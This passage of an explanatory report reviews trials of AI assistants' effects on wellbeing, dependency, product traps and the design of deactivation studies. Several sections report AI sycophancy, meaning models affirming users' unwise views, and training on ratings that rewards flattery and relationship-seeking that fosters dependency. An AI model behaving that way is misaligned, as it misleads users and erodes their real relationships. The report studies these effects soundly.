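| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues say the 23.0% of participants who came to want the AI more but like it less showed signals of dependency. But wanting rose for 68.2% of people and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% (0.682 × 0.411) would show this combination. The actual figure is lower because people who came to like the AI more also tended to want it more. The classification also ignores the size of the changes, so it includes people whose liking barely fell. The 23% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of users who are becoming addicted.

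The randomised comparison is more informative. An estimated 25% of people who talked to a relationship-seeking model showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of those who talked to a relationship-avoiding one, based on the published odds ratio. That is one extra person for every 23 who talked to the relationship-seeking model. The difference was larger, at one extra person in every 11, when a relationship-seeking model combined with emotional topics was compared with a relationship-avoiding model combined with political topics. The AI's style therefore made the pattern more common, but most of the people who showed it would probably have done so with a relationship-avoiding model too.

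### Did the conversations improve wellbeing?

Relationship-seeking models did not improve people's wellbeing, so improved wellbeing does not explain why people were sad to lose them. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These estimates are precise enough that an effect on emotional health as large as the 0.06 SD from leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial is unlikely. People on both sides of the comparison talked to an AI, so the results do not show that talking to one has no effect.

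On average, relationship-seeking models improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale than relationship-avoiding models did. That boost shrank over the month. A developer who measured mood at the end of each session would have recorded a benefit that did not appear in the monthly scores.

The topic mattered more than the style. After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics had emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who had debated policy. Compared with people in the single-exposure study, the emotional group was about the same and the political group was 0.09 SD better off. (The published interval for the last figure, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on the estimate, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.) Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did no direct harm but took up time people could have spent on something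 better. This explanation depends on the comparison between studies, so the political conversations may not have helped anyone.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found a similar pattern after a single conversation. They had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, for 20 minutes. Most sought advice about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had sought personal advice reported following it, and 59.5% of the control group reported following the chatbot's advice about hobbies.

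The advice did not make people measurably happier. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored about 0.09 SDs lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of wellbeing. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The early difference isn't necessarily an effect of the advice, because thinking about a problem for 20 minutes may lower anyone's mood, with or without an AI.

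The follow-up result also doesn't show that the advice was useless. People who followed it improved by 0.11 more than those who didn't, though this is only a correlation and was at least as strong for advice about hobbies. Even if following personal advice did cause a gain of 0.11, raising the share of people who follow advice by 16 percentage points would increase average wellbeing by only 0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02, too little for the trial to detect. The result does suggest that whether people follow advice is a separate question from whether it helps them. More than 60% of participants followed even the advice that a language model rated as high-stakes, so a high rate of following advice is poor evidence that the advice is good.

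### When an assistant always takes your side

An assistant can give bad advice by agreeing too readily. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of sycophantic AI, which it defines as AI that actively affirms what users think. The longest study lasted three weeks and divided 1,364 Americans into four groups. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that supported their views in one group, stayed neutral in another and challenged them in the third. The fourth group had no assigned conversations.

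People who talked to the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social lives afterward than those who talked to the neutral one, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 SD). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. In the two-week break from AI, by contrast, people who stopped using assistants saw more people in person. If both results are right, an assistant can affect people's relationships by reducing the time they spend with others and also by making them less satisfied with the same amount of contact.

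The researchers attribute this to the AI raising people's standards. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The gap between willingness to ask friends and family for personal advice and willingness to ask the AI was also smaller in the sycophantic group. In a separate study of 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI led participants to expect that being understood by a friend, relative or partner would take more effort (0.18 SD).

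The drop in satisfaction warrants caution because it was an exploratory outcome, and three of the four main outcomes showed no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups. Those three were whether participants felt understood by other people, how open they were to being wrong, and how favourably they rated themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone, so that agreement could do the most damage. People who mostly use an assistant for practical requests, such as recipes, would be less exposed to this kind of agreement.

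The trial also doesn't show that sycophantic AI is worse for people's social lives than no AI. The group without conversations completed only the first and last surveys, but the researchers measured social satisfaction weekly. The comparison of 5.51 with 5.70 is therefore between two kinds of AI, and the neutral one might have raised satisfaction. The sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions did not differ in their effects on emotional wellbeing.

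### What training on immediate ratings rewards

Developers often train assistants on people's ratings of replies or their choices between two replies. They train a second model to predict these judgments, then adjust the assistant to produce replies that the model predicts people will prefer. If people consistently prefer warmer replies, the assistant will become warmer. Most of these judgments come from single interactions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking had its largest advantage in the first conversation, at 11 points, and this fell to 4 points by the twentieth. A developer who relied on the first conversation would have overestimated the later advantage.

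Collecting ratings later would help, but probably not enough. The relationship-seeking models were still rated higher after twenty conversations, so training on those later ratings would still favour them, though less strongly. Ratings also peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5), so training on them wouldn't keep making an assistant more effusive. But attachment and demand for future companionship peaked at about the same level. The researchers scored 100 models, and the median one released in 2025 was already at about 0.28.

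Asking users how helpful a model is could work better. Participants found the relationship-seeking models no more helpful than the others, so a developer who asked about helpfulness would have had no reason to prefer them. But this wouldn't work for sycophancy, because people in the three-week trial rated conversations with the sycophantic AI as more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging versions. Someone who has just been told she was right to end a friendship may sincerely believe she got good advice.

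Letting users choose an assistant's style has the same weakness. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions and pick the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice still deserves some weight, because feeling understood has value in itself. But they chose after three short exchanges, before they could have noticed any effect on how they felt about their friends.

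Training an assistant directly on long-term wellbeing would be much harder than training it on ratings. The month-long trial produced 37,556 ratings of how engaging the AI was but only about 1,800 final wellbeing scores. If someone's score falls by a point over a month, it is nearly impossible to tell which of several hundred replies contributed. Developers will probably keep training assistants on ratings, but they could use randomised trials to choose between finished versions. If a new version gained 5 points in immediate ratings but left people less satisfied with their friends after a month, the developer would have a reason not to release it.

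None of these trials trained an assistant on ratings and then followed its users, so the link from training to long-term harm is still an inference. The evidence for the first step is stronger. Kirk and colleagues found in *PRISM-X* that training on ratings can make a model more flattering. The steering experiment suggests that warmth and sycophancy are also hard to separate, since the model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest. Those settings were more extreme than any the participants used, but a developer who trains for warmth may also get some flattery.

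## When the value of an assistant depends on who else uses it

In the trials described so far, each participant gave up an assistant, started using one or got a different version while most people around them carried on as before. This affects the results if people without a product are worse off mainly because others still have it. Suppose the caterer's rivals all use assistants to answer enquiries within minutes, even at midnight. She would lose clients if she alone stopped using hers, but if all the caterers stopped, every client would wait until morning for a reply and she would get her evenings back. She could therefore want $50 to give up her assistant for a month while wishing that no caterer had one.

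A non-user externality is the effect that a product's users have on people who don't use it. It is negative when a caterer without an AI assistant loses clients because rivals use one. It can be positive, for example when a non-user gets clearer instructions from a colleague who wrote them with an assistant.

### The two parts of the price

Let u(a, b) be the caterer's wellbeing in dollars. Here a is 1 if she uses the product and 0 if she doesn't, and b is 1 if other people use it and 0 if nobody else does. The price she would need to quit alone is

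u(1, 1) − u(0, 1) = [u(1, 1) − u(0, 0)] + [u(0, 0) − u(0, 1)]

The first bracket is the product's benefit to her, compared with a world without it. The second is the loss she avoids by not being the only caterer without an assistant. Suppose midnight enquiries make her month $10 worse than if no caterer had an assistant, and being the only one without an assistant would make it $60 worse. Her price is then −10 + 60 = $50.

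A valuation survey would count the $50 as consumer surplus, although she would be $10 better off if assistants disappeared from her trade. Habit and poor self-control can also make a price misleading, but she has predicted everything correctly and kept to her plans, so her price accurately measures what she would lose by quitting alone.

### Pricing TikTok in three ways

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured both parts of the price for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited more than 1,000 American college students for experiments on TikTok and Instagram, with map apps as a comparison. Using a version of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, they made each student a series of yes-or-no offers until they had narrowed the student's price for four weeks to a $20 range.

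Students first named a price for quitting while everyone else at their university kept their accounts. The researchers then described a mass deactivation, which they would carry out if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at the university. They would pay all participants to deactivate and expected 90% to comply. Each student named a second price for quitting under those conditions.

Finally, each student chose between deactivating every participant's account, including her own, and leaving things as they were. Students who chose deactivation said how much money they would forgo to get it, and the others said how much they would need to be paid to accept it. The researchers promised to pay everyone else exactly what they required, so a student didn't have to worry about making others worse off. If the student who decided went back to the platform, the deactivation would end for everyone,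 so she couldn't shut others out and keep her own account.

| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram | Map apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to quit alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Price to quit when others also quit | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Value of keeping the product for everyone | −$24 | −$6 | +$17 |
| Implied cost of being left out | $79 | $53 | $32 |

The last row is the first minus the third. For TikTok, it gives

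55 = −24 + 79

Adding up individual prices would imply that TikTok creates $5,500 of surplus for every 100 users. But those 100 users would together pay $2,400 to have the platform removed for all of them. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people choose to use a product but would be better off if nobody used it.

Students who didn't use TikTok would pay even more to remove it, $65 on average. Including them brings the overall average to −$43. They made up 48% of the final sample but 34% of the students who started the survey, partly because they didn't have to agree to deactivate anything. If they had made up 34% of the final sample, the average would be about −$38.

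The second price helps to show why the trap would be hard to escape. If a student's wellbeing is $0 when neither she nor other students use TikTok, the averages imply the following values:

| | Few others on campus use TikTok | Most others use TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | +$39 | −$24 |
| She doesn't use it | $0 | −$79 |

The student is better off using TikTok by $39 or $55, depending on what the others do. But if everyone uses it, each ends up at −$24, instead of $0 if everyone quit. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Students who agreed to quit together would each be tempted to go back. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some may enjoy being among the few with access, or may like using the platform for information but not for interacting with people they know.

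### How far to trust the negative values

The researchers didn't recruit two-thirds of the students at any university, so no mass deactivation took place and nobody experienced a campus without TikTok. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception. Students in the Instagram experiment put the chance of a mass deactivation at about 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly, so doubts about whether it would happen probably don't explain the negative values.

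The result is much clearer for TikTok than for Instagram. Based on the published spread of answers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −$34 to −$14 for TikTok and −$20 to +$7 for Instagram. The average Instagram user may therefore have been no worse off because of the platform, although 46% of Instagram users would have paid to remove it, compared with 60% of TikTok users.

The map apps raise a further doubt, because few people feel left out when others use Google Maps, yet its users' average valuation was still $32 lower for removing the apps for everyone than for quitting alone. Some of this drop may reflect students' dislike of large technology companies or other people's phone use. Careless answers could also contribute, because the scale ran from about $0 to $200 for quitting alone and from −$200 to $200 for removing the product for everyone. Random answers would average about $100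 on the first scale and $0 on the second.

If such causes explained the whole $32 and affected social media equally, the corrected value of keeping TikTok would be +$8, and of keeping Instagram +$26. That correction is probably too large, since some of the fall for map apps may be a real externality. The fall was also $21 larger for Instagram than for map apps, a statistically significant difference. There is good evidence that social media harms people who leave it, but it is less certain that the average user would be better off without it.

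"Wish it did not exist" also overstates the views of many TikTok users. Only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, while 60% would pay for a campus-wide four-week break. For Instagram, 57% would prefer a world without it and 46% would pay for the break. The question about a world without the platform concerned permanent abolition rather than a month's break, and it involved no money.

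The samples were also selective. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in a deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% still preferred a world without Instagram, a smaller share than among those who agreed.

The researchers asked people who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it. The most common reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. But self-control problems alone can't easily explain the prices, because someone who mainly wanted help to stop could have accepted a small payment to quit while others kept using the platform.

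People may also overestimate how bad it would be to be left out. In the 2018 Facebook trial, people felt slightly better after leaving without their friends, yet still wanted payment to stay away. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, suggests that some may have wanted to do what people around them were doing, even if it made them somewhat less happy. Alternatively, students may misjudge how they would feel after a few weeks away. If so, some could leave on their own and be better off, and would stay only because they wrongly expected to feel worse.

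### Parents who buy AI because other parents do

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, looked for a similar conflict in parents' decisions about AI. Their two main experiments included 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month subscription to Claude Pro, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. They gave separate answers for scenarios in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in 100 would receive either the subscription or money, based on their answer for the scenario closest to the real figure.

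In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every 10-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. The increase from 20% to 80% therefore added about $11, taking the average from roughly $17 to $28, a rise of more than 60%. In a smaller experiment, where each parent saw only one scenario, the average was 45% higher at 80% use ($26.02) than at 20% ($17.98). The effect clearly doesn't depend on seeing the scenarios side by side, though doing so may have exaggerated it somewhat in the first experiment.

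All parents in the first experiment read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students use it. About half, chosen at random, also read about a field experiment in which students who had used GPT scored nearly 20% lower on quantitative reasoning once they no longer had it.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average WTP for the subscription | $22.88 | $22.52 |
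| Would prefer that no student could use AI | 44% | 57% |

The warning made parents much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills and increased support for a ban by 13 percentage points. But it had almost no effect on what they would pay. Bursztyn and colleagues describe this as a rat race, in which a parent may think that AI harms learning and still buy it so that her child doesn't fall behind.

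Warnings did reduce demand in other versions of the experiment. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a second experiment in which parents did not read about AI's benefits. The warning lowered their average willingness to pay by $4.22, or 19%. Demand was also lower in a later experiment with a stronger warning. In both experiments, parents still offered to pay more when more of their children's peers used AI. This suggests that warnings can reduce demand without removing the pressure to keep up.

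Competition also doesn't fully explain why willingness to pay hardly moved in the first experiment. A worried parent might still buy the subscription, but the most she would pay should fall by the value she places on avoiding the harm. The formal model in the working paper allows for an offsetting effect. If AI weakens all students' skills, and a person's skills are worth more when other people are skilled too, each child loses less by having weaker skills. Parents may also have believed the warning but expected their own child to use AI sensibly.

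Parents could have taken other families' use as a sign that AI was good. To test this, the researchers told 674 parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, with both figures drawn from real survey responses. The higher figure raised ratings of Claude Pro by only 0.18 points on a ten-point scale (interval −0.19 to 0.55) and had no significant effect on support for a ban. A small effect on perceived quality is still possible, but it is unlikely to explain most of the increase in willingness to pay.

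It is harder to tell how many parents are in a trap. In the first experiment, 458 parents preferred a ban but had a teenager who used AI. When the researchers asked why they allowed it, about 20% (roughly 92 people, or 9% of all parents in the experiment) said their child might otherwise be at a disadvantage. Others said they limited or supervised its use, allowed it only outside schoolwork, or couldn't control it. The 9% is probably too low, because people don't mention every reason in a short answer, but counting all 458 would be an overestimate.

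The researchers also didn't ask parents how much they would pay to remove AI from every student's schoolwork. Without that amount, nobody can repeat the TikTok calculation for AI or say whether its overall value to these parents is negative.

In a further experiment with 202 parents, 56% supported banning Photomath, an app that solves maths problems, compared with 39% for Khanmigo, which tutors students. Use by other teenagers increased parents' willingness to pay by similar amounts for both. Parents can therefore feel pressure to buy a tool even if they would be happy for every student to have it.

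### When adults use assistants

Students are likely to use assistants just to keep up with one another, because they compete for grades and a limited number of university places. Similarly, if an assistant improves every application for the same job, the employer reads better letters but still hires one person. Other uses, such as a caterer checking an allergen sheet or someone working out what a diagnosis means, leave nobody else worse off.

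Surveys of AI users don't separate these cases. Respondents put a price on losing AI themselves, presumably while everyone else kept it, so the $172 billion estimate includes whatever people would pay to avoid being left out. The average user would be worse off because AI exists only if that amount exceeded the average price of $124.50 a month. For TikTok, that amount was about 1.4 times the price of quitting while others stayed. Nobody has measured this ratio for adults who use assistants, and there is no good reason to assume it is the same.

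Some evidence of pressure comes from the workplace. Allwork.Space's *AI Has Created a Workplace Arms Race Workers Can't Afford to Opt* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, observed a 200-person American technology company for eight months. As employees worked faster with AI, the company's expectations grew. Product managers took on coding, and engineers spent more time reviewing colleagues' AI-assisted work. An employee who gave up AI would have to meet the new expectations without it, so she might ask for a lot of money to give it up even if AI had made everyone's job worse. But the study had no comparison company, so it can't show how much of the change AI caused.

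Social pressure can also discourage people from using AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* reports a field experiment in which 450 American remote workers followed AI recommendations less often, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them. Adults may therefore lose approval if they use an assistant, even though teenagers may fall behind without one.

Assistants could also make people worse off by weakening something they share. *Braess’s Paradox of Generative AI* (2025) models people who choose between generative AI and an online forum that becomes more useful as more people use it. Suppose a caterers' forum is worth $40 a month to each member when everyone takes part but only $10 once most have left, while an assistant is worth $30. If enough members leave to try the assistant, the rest will follow. Each would then want $20 to give up the assistant alone, since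 the nearly empty forum is worth $10. Yet all of them would be $10 better off if the assistant had never existed:

20 = −10 + 30

The $30 is the loss to someone who stays on the forum after the others leave. In reality, some members might value the assistant at far more than $40, and a forum might survive with fewer people, so the model doesn't show that this is common.

Two other mathematical models reach similar conclusions. In *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025), people share the results of joint work, and even a tiny improvement from AI can lead them to stop making an effort, leaving a much worse result for everyone. Plotkin's *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) assumes that training on AI-generated material makes later models less accurate and varied. It can then be sensible for each person to use AI even though the total effect is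 harmful. Both papers describe what could happen, and neither measures the effect on real users.

Assistants may also affect people who don't use them. If assistants reduce contact between people, as the two-week break from AI suggests, the people whom users stop calling may lose company too. The caterer's sister could become lonelier because of an assistant she has never used, and neither a survey of users nor a trial that follows only the caterer would detect it.

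### Paying one person to stop, or removing the tool from everyone

Paying one person to stop using an assistant measures what she loses while others keep using it, u(1, 1) − u(0, 1). Removing the assistant from her and everyone around her measures what she loses when nobody has it, u(1, 1) − u(0, 0). The two losses differ by the non-user externality, u(0, 1) − u(0, 0), which is the effect of other people's use on someone who doesn't use the assistant. Either loss can be larger.

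Suppose 30 students in a class compete for ten scholarships, and an assistant adds five marks to the coursework of anyone who uses it. A student who gives it up alone loses five marks and perhaps her scholarship. If the whole class gives it up, everyone loses five marks and the same ten students win. A trial that paid individual students to stop using the assistant would make it look valuable, while a trial that removed it from the whole class would show no effect on who won. If students also learned more without it, the second trial could show that they were better off.

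In an office, by contrast, an employee could lose less by giving up her assistant if her colleagues kept theirs. She might ask a colleague to produce a summary with his, and lose very little. If the firm removed the tool from everyone, she would have nobody to ask. In this case, a trial in which one person per team gave up the assistant would underestimate what the firm would lose by removing it from everyone.

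The two-week trial with ChatGPT users belongs to the first type, since participants gave up AI while most of their relatives and colleagues presumably still had it. We can't infer from their drop in loneliness what would happen if a whole town gave up AI. More people would be looking for someone to talk to, which might reduce loneliness further. But they would also ask each other for more favours, which participants in the Korean diary study already saw as a burden.

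Researchers who randomise whole classes or firms need to choose groups that contain most of the people who affect one another. A firm that removes AI from its own staff still competes with firms that use it, and students in a class without assistants may compete for university places with students at other schools who have them, so removing the tool from one group would capture only part of the externality. The same applies to the TikTok study, because a campus-wide break would leave the rest of the world on the platform.

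The right comparison also depends on the decision. The caterer needs to know what would happen if she alone cancelled her subscription, while a school that sets rules for all its students needs to know what would happen if none of them had the tool.

Developers should measure both how much money users would want in return for quitting alone and how much they value keeping the assistant for everyone, because a developer can raise the first without improving the product. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that a company can increase demand by making life worse for non-users. Apple's green message bubbles may do this by marking out people who don't have an iPhone. An assistant's developer could have a similar effect by letting only account holders open shared projects. If users then wanted more money to quit alone, but placed no more value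 on keeping the assistant for everyone, the change would have made it harder to leave without making users better off.

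## Confounds that are specific to AI assistants

AI assistants are harder to remove from participants' lives than Facebook. Researchers who deactivated people's Facebook accounts knew what they had removed and could check several times a day that the accounts were still inactive. But AI answers appear inside other products, and some employers expect their staff to use AI. Participants can also ask an assistant to fill in the surveys that are supposed to measure its effects.

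### Deciding what counts as stopping

A participant who gives up ChatGPT and searches Google instead will often still get an AI-written answer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports two estimates of how often Google shows an AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary links. Similarweb's estimate was 43% of searches in July 2026, up from about 15%, and Semrush's was 48%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found a lower share, about 18%, in its panel's browsing records, and panel members very rarely clicked on the sources cited in the summaries.

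Suppose the caterer normally asks her assistant 20 questions a day. If she takes them all to Google while she is meant to be avoiding AI, and 45% produce an AI Overview, she will still get nine AI answers a day. If the effect of stopping is proportional to the number of AI answers she loses, a true effect of 0.20 SD will be measured as 0.11 SD. Leftover AI use usually makes an assistant's benefit or harm look smaller than it is.

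*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a trial that blocked a fixed list of web addresses. This works for a chatbot with its own site, but it can't remove an AI summary from a page of search results without blocking the whole page. A list can also miss AI on sites that people don't think of as assistants. For example, *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment in which The Washington Post put AI answers above its own site's search results for 10,922 readers and showed 26,639 others the ordinary results. AI features in office software and phones raise the same problem.

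Participants can't reliably report this use themselves, because they could break the study's rules every day without knowing it. In a survey described in Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of American adults said they at least sometimes came across AI summaries in search results, but another 13% weren't sure how often they did.

Researchers could have the extension count AI answers in both arms or hide them in one, depending on the question. If the trial is meant to help someone decide whether to cancel her subscription, it should leave them in place, because she will still see AI Overviews after she cancels. A trial meant to measure the effects of living without generative AI has to remove them.

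### When people have more than one assistant

If a trial blocked only ChatGPT, many participants would use Claude or Gemini instead. Suppose that, compared with having no assistant, ChatGPT improves a user's wellbeing by 0.20 SD and Gemini would improve it by 0.18 SD. If the user switched to Gemini, blocking ChatGPT would lower their wellbeing by only 0.02 SD. That difference correctly estimates what ChatGPT adds for someone who can use Gemini, but it greatly understates the effect of having an assistant at all.

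Zhao and colleagues avoided most of this by blocking many services at once. But they could detect only messages sent to ChatGPT, so they counted a person who used Gemini on her phone as having complied unless she told them.

In their follow-up survey two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the one-day group. But ChatGPT records from 172 people in the two-week group and 154 in the one-day group showed no significant difference in how much their use had changed. The two-week group may have cut back on other assistants, or exaggerated how much they had changed. The records are also noisy, and only about half of the original participants shared them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need records from every assistant a person uses, along with app-usage data from their phone.

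### When a job assumes an assistant

An analyst's manager may expect three reports a week because AI makes three possible. If the analyst joins a trial in which she has to stop using AI, she will start missing her targets. Her stress will make the assistant look good for her wellbeing, although part of the stress comes from the targets. If her manager had never raised them, going without AI might have done her little harm.

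It is hard to know how many people are in her position. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, asking workers which of their regular tasks they used generative AI for. Adoption exceeded 20% in four out of five occupations, but it exceeded 70% in only one out of six and for no single task. In most jobs, then, many people still do the same work without AI, so an employer can hardly treat it as essential. Employers are more likely to expect AI use in management, business, finance and computing, where adoption is highest, though high use doesn't prove that they require it.

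Even a minority of such workers could determine a trial's result. Suppose 30% of participants have jobs that assume AI, and a break lowers their wellbeing by 0.30 SD. The other 70% feel better by 0.05 SD. The average effect of the break is

(0.30 × −0.30) + (0.70 × 0.05) = −0.055 SD

The assistant would seem to benefit its users, even though most of them felt better without it. Selection can also bias the result in the opposite direction, because people who can't do their jobs without AI are unlikely to volunteer.

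Researchers can ask participants at the start whether their employers expect them to use AI, then report results separately for those who say yes. They could let participants keep using AI for work but not for anything else, which would measure the effect of personal use. This would be hard to enforce for people who use one account for both. Bick and colleagues found evidence that taking up AI at work leads people to use it elsewhere, which means many participants will use it for both. Researchers could also ask managers to lower participants' targets during the break, which would come closer to measuring the effect of the tool itself.

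### Work that waits until the assistant returns

In the Korean diary study, some participants put tasks off until they could use language models again. A short trial in which people do this will measure only part of the harm of losing an assistant, and it may even count the delay as a benefit, because people who postpone work have more free time.

Suppose the caterer has 20 jobs to do in a fortnight, each taking half an hour with her assistant and an hour without it. Each extra hour of work lowers her average wellbeing for the fortnight by 0.02 SD, and each hour saved raises it by the same amount. Separately, the break raises her wellbeing by 0.10 SD because she sees more of her sister.

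| | She does all 20 jobs | She does 8 and postpones 12 |
|---|---|---|
| More time with her sister | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Jobs that take longer | 10 hours: −0.20 | 4 hours: −0.08 |
| Jobs put off | None | 6 hours saved: +0.12 |
| **Effect during the break** | **−0.10** | **+0.14** |
| Effect of the backlog in the next fortnight | None | 6 hours: −0.12 |

She can't postpone her work forever, so if she gave up the assistant for good, each fortnight would look like the first column and she would be worse off. But if a trial ended with the break, researchers would record the second column and conclude that she was better off without the assistant.

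If many people in the ChatGPT trial had done this, we would expect shorter working hours during the break and a burst of AI use afterwards. Working time did not change significantly, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 0.2 SD. In the two weeks after the break, the two-week group sent an average of 3.7 fewer messages to ChatGPT than in the two weeks before the study, give or take 4.6. However, a surge on the first day back might not show up in a two-week total. People could also have kept their hours the same by doing easier tasks and putting off the difficult ones.

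The best protection is to keep measuring wellbeing after access returns, until people have cleared their backlog, and to average over the whole period. In the example, the average is (0.14 − 0.12) / 2 = +0.01 SD a fortnight. This removes the false benefit but doesn't give the −0.10, because she eventually did 12 of her jobs with the assistant. To estimate the effect of stopping for good, researchers need breaks so long that work can't wait until access returns. They should also ask participants what they have postponed.

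### What people do instead

The effect of removing an assistant also depends on what takes its place, so the same assistant can seem harmful in one trial and harmless in another.

Suppose a break raises wellbeing by 0.60 SD for people who turn to friends and family, does nothing for those who turn to a search engine, and lowers it by 0.10 SD for those who scroll through social media instead:

| | Friends and family | Search engine | Social media | Average effect of the break |
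|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 20% | 60% | 20% | +0.10 SD |
| Trial B | 5% | 60% | 35% | −0.005 SD |

Both results are correct, but Trial A's would be misleading if someone applied it to Trial B's participants, who might live alone or work nights.

Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed and used a language model to sort the written answers into themes. People described an improvement in 41.5% of answers and worse or mixed results in 8.8%. Only 7.7%, or about 20 people if everyone who finished the survey answered, mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Free time or fewer distractions (9.2%) and feeling more present in conversations (8.5%) came up about as often. The 7.7% figure probably understates how often people turned to someone else, since the question wasn't about that.

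If asking people for help caused most of the fall in loneliness during the break from the assistant, the result may not carry over to users who have nobody to ask. Researchers could investigate this by asking participants each evening what they did instead of using the assistant. Those answers alone wouldn't prove that asking people reduced loneliness, because people with close friends may differ in other ways. Researchers could test this better by randomly assigning some people in the break to ring a friend when they had a question, and others to use a search engine.

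### Skills that change over months

Someone who has used an assistant for two years may be somewhat out of practice at working without it, and may take months to recover. Suppose a caterer took 30 minutes to write a quote before she had an assistant and takes 10 minutes with it. When she stops using it, her first quotes take 50 minutes, but after three months she is back to 30.

A two-week trial would find that the assistant saves a user 40 minutes per quote she writes, but the lasting saving is 20. The other 20 minutes come from skill she lost while using the assistant. The trial counts that loss as a benefit of the assistant because it makes her slower when she works without it.

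A short trial can also end before any benefits of relearning appear. At the end of the break from ChatGPT, the two groups did not differ significantly in how competent or autonomous they felt. Two weeks later, the two-week group scored 0.18 SD higher on both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these effects may take longer to develop. But participants could use AI again by then, so they may have felt more capable because they had it back. They may also have been proud of managing without it. The result for autonomy was only just significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

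Researchers need to test a skill to find out whether people have regained it. Participants could write a quote or solve a problem without AI before the break, at the end of it and several months later. These tests would only show how established users recover. Measuring the original loss requires a trial that starts with new users and follows them for at least as long as the skill takes to fade.

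Such trials are getting harder to run. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users rely on AI for more of their tasks. The researchers expect adoption within occupations to keep deepening if people are learning with use. An estimate from 2026 may therefore be too small for the same people in 2028.

### A product that changes during the trial

ChatGPT changed while Zhao and colleagues were studying it. They ran the trial in two waves, with 105 people from 6 May to 9 June 2026 and 520 from 2 June to 7 July. On 5 May, OpenAI had begun replacing ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims than the old one on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine and law. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 28 May made the model's answers shorter and more natural in everyday conversation.

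If everyone in a wave started on the same day, the first wave's two-week break ended about two days before the 28 May update changed the assistant's style. The second wave's break began around 9 June, just as OpenAI started giving free users answers that drew more on their past chats. The one-day group could try this feature while the two-week group was still on its break.

These changes affect what the trial measured, although the random assignment still holds because both groups lived through the same weeks. An improvement makes the group that keeps the assistant better off, so the break looks less beneficial. An unpopular change makes the break look more beneficial. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) classifies the ways companies disrupt people's relationships with chatbots, and includes the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI retired that model in February 2026. In a trial running that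 month, some people in the control group might have been upset at losing it, which would have made giving up ChatGPT look more beneficial.

The changes during the 2026 trial were probably too small to matter much for loneliness, but researchers can't check this by comparing the waves. With only 105 people, the first wave's estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.2 SD, twice the size of the published effect. Researchers could start similar numbers of people every week, so that each version of the product had its own comparison, and record which model each person used. They could also run a fixed version themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did in their steering experiment, but by the time they publish, nobody may be using anything like it.

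### Survey answers written by AI

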